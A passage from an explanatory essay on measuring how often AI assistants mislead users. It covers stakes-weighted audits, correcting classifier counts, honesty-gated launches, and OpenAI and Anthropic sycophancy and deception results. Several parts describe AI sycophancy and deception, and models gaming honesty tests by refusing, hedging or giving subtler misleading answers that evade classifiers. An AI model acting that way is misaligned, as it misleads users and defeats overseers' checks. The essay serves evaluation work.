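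Weighting the sample by stakes makes better use of reviewers. Suppose health, law, money and relationships make up 10% of conversations. A plain random sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 of these. The company could instead take 1,500 from these high-stakes subjects and 1,500 from all the others. Say reviewers find 30 misleading conversations in the high-stakes half (2%) and 6 in the other (0.4%). The overall rate is then

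$$0.10 \times 2\% + 0.90 \times 0.4\% = 0.56\%$$

Dividing all 36 cases by 3,000 would give 1.2%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents risky conversations. The company can also weight misleading answers by harm. High-stakes subjects account for 36% of the misleading conversations, but if a misleading answer in those subjects does ten times as much damage as one elsewhere, they account for 85% of the damage.

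At 15 minutes per conversation, the audit takes 750 hours of expert time. Its main weakness is that reviewers miss things. If they catch only half of the misleading conversations, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the share that are misleading, not 0.1%. Reviewers also see only the transcript, so they judge what a user would probably have believed.

### Correcting a classifier's count

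An automated classifier, usually a language model with written criteria, can check far more conversations than experts can. It detects the same things as an audit but makes more mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of misleading conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest conversations it does not flag.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

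$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of conversations as misleading, the estimated true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 128 are misleading, and the classifier flags 103 of those along with 197 of the other 9,872. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms, and the 3% flag rate is more than double the estimated true rate.

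The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of conversations that people have also labelled. This accounts for most of the cost. When the problem is rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimate of how common it is. With the same 3% of conversations flagged, the estimated share of misleading conversations would be zero if specificity were 97% and 2.5% if it were 99%. To know the specificity to within half a point, the company needs about 3,000 conversations that people have labelled as not misleading. Even then, the estimated share could range from 0.6% to 1.9%.

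Lee and colleagues suggest labelling unequal numbers of honest and misleading conversations to reduce this uncertainty. In the example, their variance formula gives a ratio of about 27 honest conversations to each misleading one, because false alarms among the honest majority cause most of the uncertainty.

The correction is unreliable when labels are scarce or the classifier is weak. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an audit of AI recommendations for items that weren't in the catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator of its formula is small, as it is for a classifier that does little better than guessing.

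A classifier that misses most failures can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judged the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which gave almost no information about how many had gone wrong. If a classifier caught a fifth of failed conversations, raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of all conversations, about 50% would actually have failed.

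### Testing versions for accuracy as well as approval

Most companies already run A/B tests, so they could add an accuracy score to each one. Reviewers would check a random sample of conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. Companies would then see whether the version that users prefer also misleads them more.

Having reviewers check conversations for misleading answers takes far less data than looking for the same effect in ratings, and a reviewer's verdict doesn't depend on whether users notice they were misled. In the earlier example, a company needed about 500,000 ratings per version to detect that one version misled users in 1% of conversations and the other never did. If reviewers checked the conversations directly, the company would need only about 800 per version by the same rule of thumb, though that rule is rough for such rare events.

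Ordinary conversations won't reveal every fault, because few real users keep pushing a wrong answer as the simulated user did in Naveed and Fain's test. The accuracy score should therefore include scripted challenges as well as a sample of real use. The main weakness of an A/B test is that it only compares versions. If both mislead people equally often, they will score the same, so the company also needs an audit to measure the absolute rate.

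### Which measures can stop a launch

Each of these measures is suited to a different job.

| Measure | When to use it | What a bad result should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, complaints and retention | All the time | Someone reads the conversations |
| Audits, corrected classifier counts and accuracy scores | During small tests of a new version | No launch |
| Copy tests and second ratings | Before large changes | No launch until the cause is clear |
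| Outcomes weeks later | After launch | A rollback, or a fix in the next version |
| Tests kept out of training | On the final candidate only | No launch, and doubt about the other tests |

A sudden drop in user approval is worth investigating, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence of honesty. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 supports this approach, since the company gave good A/B results more weight than its expert testers' unease.

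A worse result on an honesty measure should be enough to reject a new version of an assistant, even if user satisfaction rises. If a company instead subtracted the percentage of conversations with misleading answers from the percentage of satisfied users, a version that gained three points of satisfaction and misled users in two more conversations out of every hundred would score higher than the version it replaced.

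The rule should also allow a launch only if there is evidence that the new version is no more than, say, one percentage point worse than the current one. Suppose the company instead checks only 100 high-stakes conversations from each version and blocks the launch only when the difference is statistically significant. A new version that misleads in 6% of these conversations will then usually pass, even if the current one misleads in 2%. If both versions really mislead in 2% of conversations, showing that the new one is within the one-point limit takes about 1,500 checked conversations from each, and a company that checks too few can't launch.

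Finally, a company should reserve some tests for the final candidate and not use them to train the model or choose between versions. If it builds 20 versions and picks the one with the best honesty score, it has optimised for that score, and the chosen version will probably look more honest than it is. If scores improve on the familiar tests but not on the reserved ones, the model has probably learned to pass the familiar tests without becoming more honest.

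### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is a better goal than engagement, but someone who leaves with a convincing wrong answer also thinks they have done what they came for. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped OpenAI write custom criteria for judging long, complex conversations.

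Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. After the episode, OpenAI promised to let deception block a launch too. With GPT-5, it also published its first sycophancy evaluations.

OpenAI's deception monitor, described earlier, flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. The monitor's false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, so the corrected rate is about 2.0%, if its measured accuracy holds for this mix of conversations.

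*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. Retention doesn't show whether users return out of compulsion or because of reliance they would endorse, but researchers could at least ask them in a delayed survey whether they are glad to rely on Claude as much as they do.

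Anthropic has tested Claude for sycophancy since 2022. In its automated audits, one model plays a user over dozens of exchanges, another grades Claude's replies, and people spot-check the grades. In late 2025, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1, an older model. These are relative scores, so they don't show how often Claude was sycophantic.

The same models did much worse on a harder test, which had them continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't limited the test to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced that tendency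 in Opus. A company that had run only the automated audits would have missed this weakness in Opus.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real use, in a study of a million conversations from March and April 2026. It used one classifier to find conversations in which people wanted personal guidance, and a second to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The company reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

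Anthropic then used what it had learned to train newer models. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. It also improved in other subjects, which suggests that it learned more than how to handle one kind of conversation. But a measure that has guided training is no longer fully independent, so the result would be more convincing if it also held on a test that wasn't used to guide training.

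Outsiders have examined some of these questions too. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in thousands of simulated conversations, and was somewhat concerned about sycophancy and misuse with every model except o3. A rival may be keen to find faults, but OpenAI had less opportunity to tune its models to a rival's tests than to its own. OpenAI's own monitor, however, flagged deception in o3 more than twice as often as in GPT-5. A low sycophancy score evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate of deception, so companies need to measure both. Transluce, whose test of GPT-5.6 Sol was discussed earlier, is a more independent assessor.

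All of these tests grade what the assistant writes. None of them asks users what they came to believe, as a copy test would.

### Who decides what is true

Measuring honesty requires someone to decide what is true. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth in their calculations, but human reviewers make mistakes, disagree, and can defer to the machine they are supposed to be checking. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which tends to sway reviewers towards that verdict.

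Companies can reduce these problems by having two experts judge each answer separately, without seeing the classifier's verdict, and publishing how often the two agree. When experts haven't settled a question, reviewers can check whether the assistant said so, because presenting one side of an open question as established is misleading even if that side turns out to be right.

Some tests check whether a model changes its verdict to suit the user, which is a problem even if nobody can say which verdict is correct. One that Naveed and Fain used describes the same conflict from each person's point of view and counts how often the model tells both of them that they are in the right. Another checks whether the model judges a piece of work differently when the user claims to have written it. These tests can't catch a model that tells everyone the same falsehood, so fact-checking is still necessary.

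### Privacy and the burden on users

An audit requires reading what people wrote about their health, money and marriages. Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having language models do the reading, but privacy restrictions also kept the researchers from following users across conversations. Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem, though people with the most private questions are probably the least likely to volunteer. Companies can also use conversations that users submit with their feedback, as Anthropic did for its harder sycophancy test, but only a small minority of users leave any.

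Surveys needn't burden users much. If a company with 100 million users surveys 3,000 of them a month, fewer than 1 in 2,700 will be surveyed in a given year. With 100,000 users, each would be surveyed about once every three years on average. Telling people about an error in an answer also takes up their time, but most would presumably want to know.

### Gaming the new metrics

Companies and models can game honesty measures too. An assistant can avoid misleading anyone by refusing every question, or mislead very few people by hedging every sentence. Suppose a clear answer leaves 85% of readers with the right belief, 8% with a false one and 7% unsure, while an evasive answer leaves 30% with the right belief, 5% with a false one and 65% unsure. The evasive answer scores better if the company counts only false beliefs, so a copy test should also count right ones.

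A company could also choose easy questions or define "misleading" narrowly. Both are harder if an outside assessor draws the sample and publishes the results. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. This openness helps people compare products, but it also lets developers see what to train for, so assessors should keep the test conversations secret.

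Training an assistant can also make the classifier less accurate. Suppose a new version still misleads people in 1.3% of conversations, but its misleading answers are subtler, and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. The share of flagged conversations drops from 3% to about 2.5%. If the company still uses the old sensitivity in its correction, it will calculate a rate of about 0.6% and wrongly conclude that the rate has halved. To avoid this, it has to collect fresh human labels for every new version, including for conversations that the classifier didn't flag.
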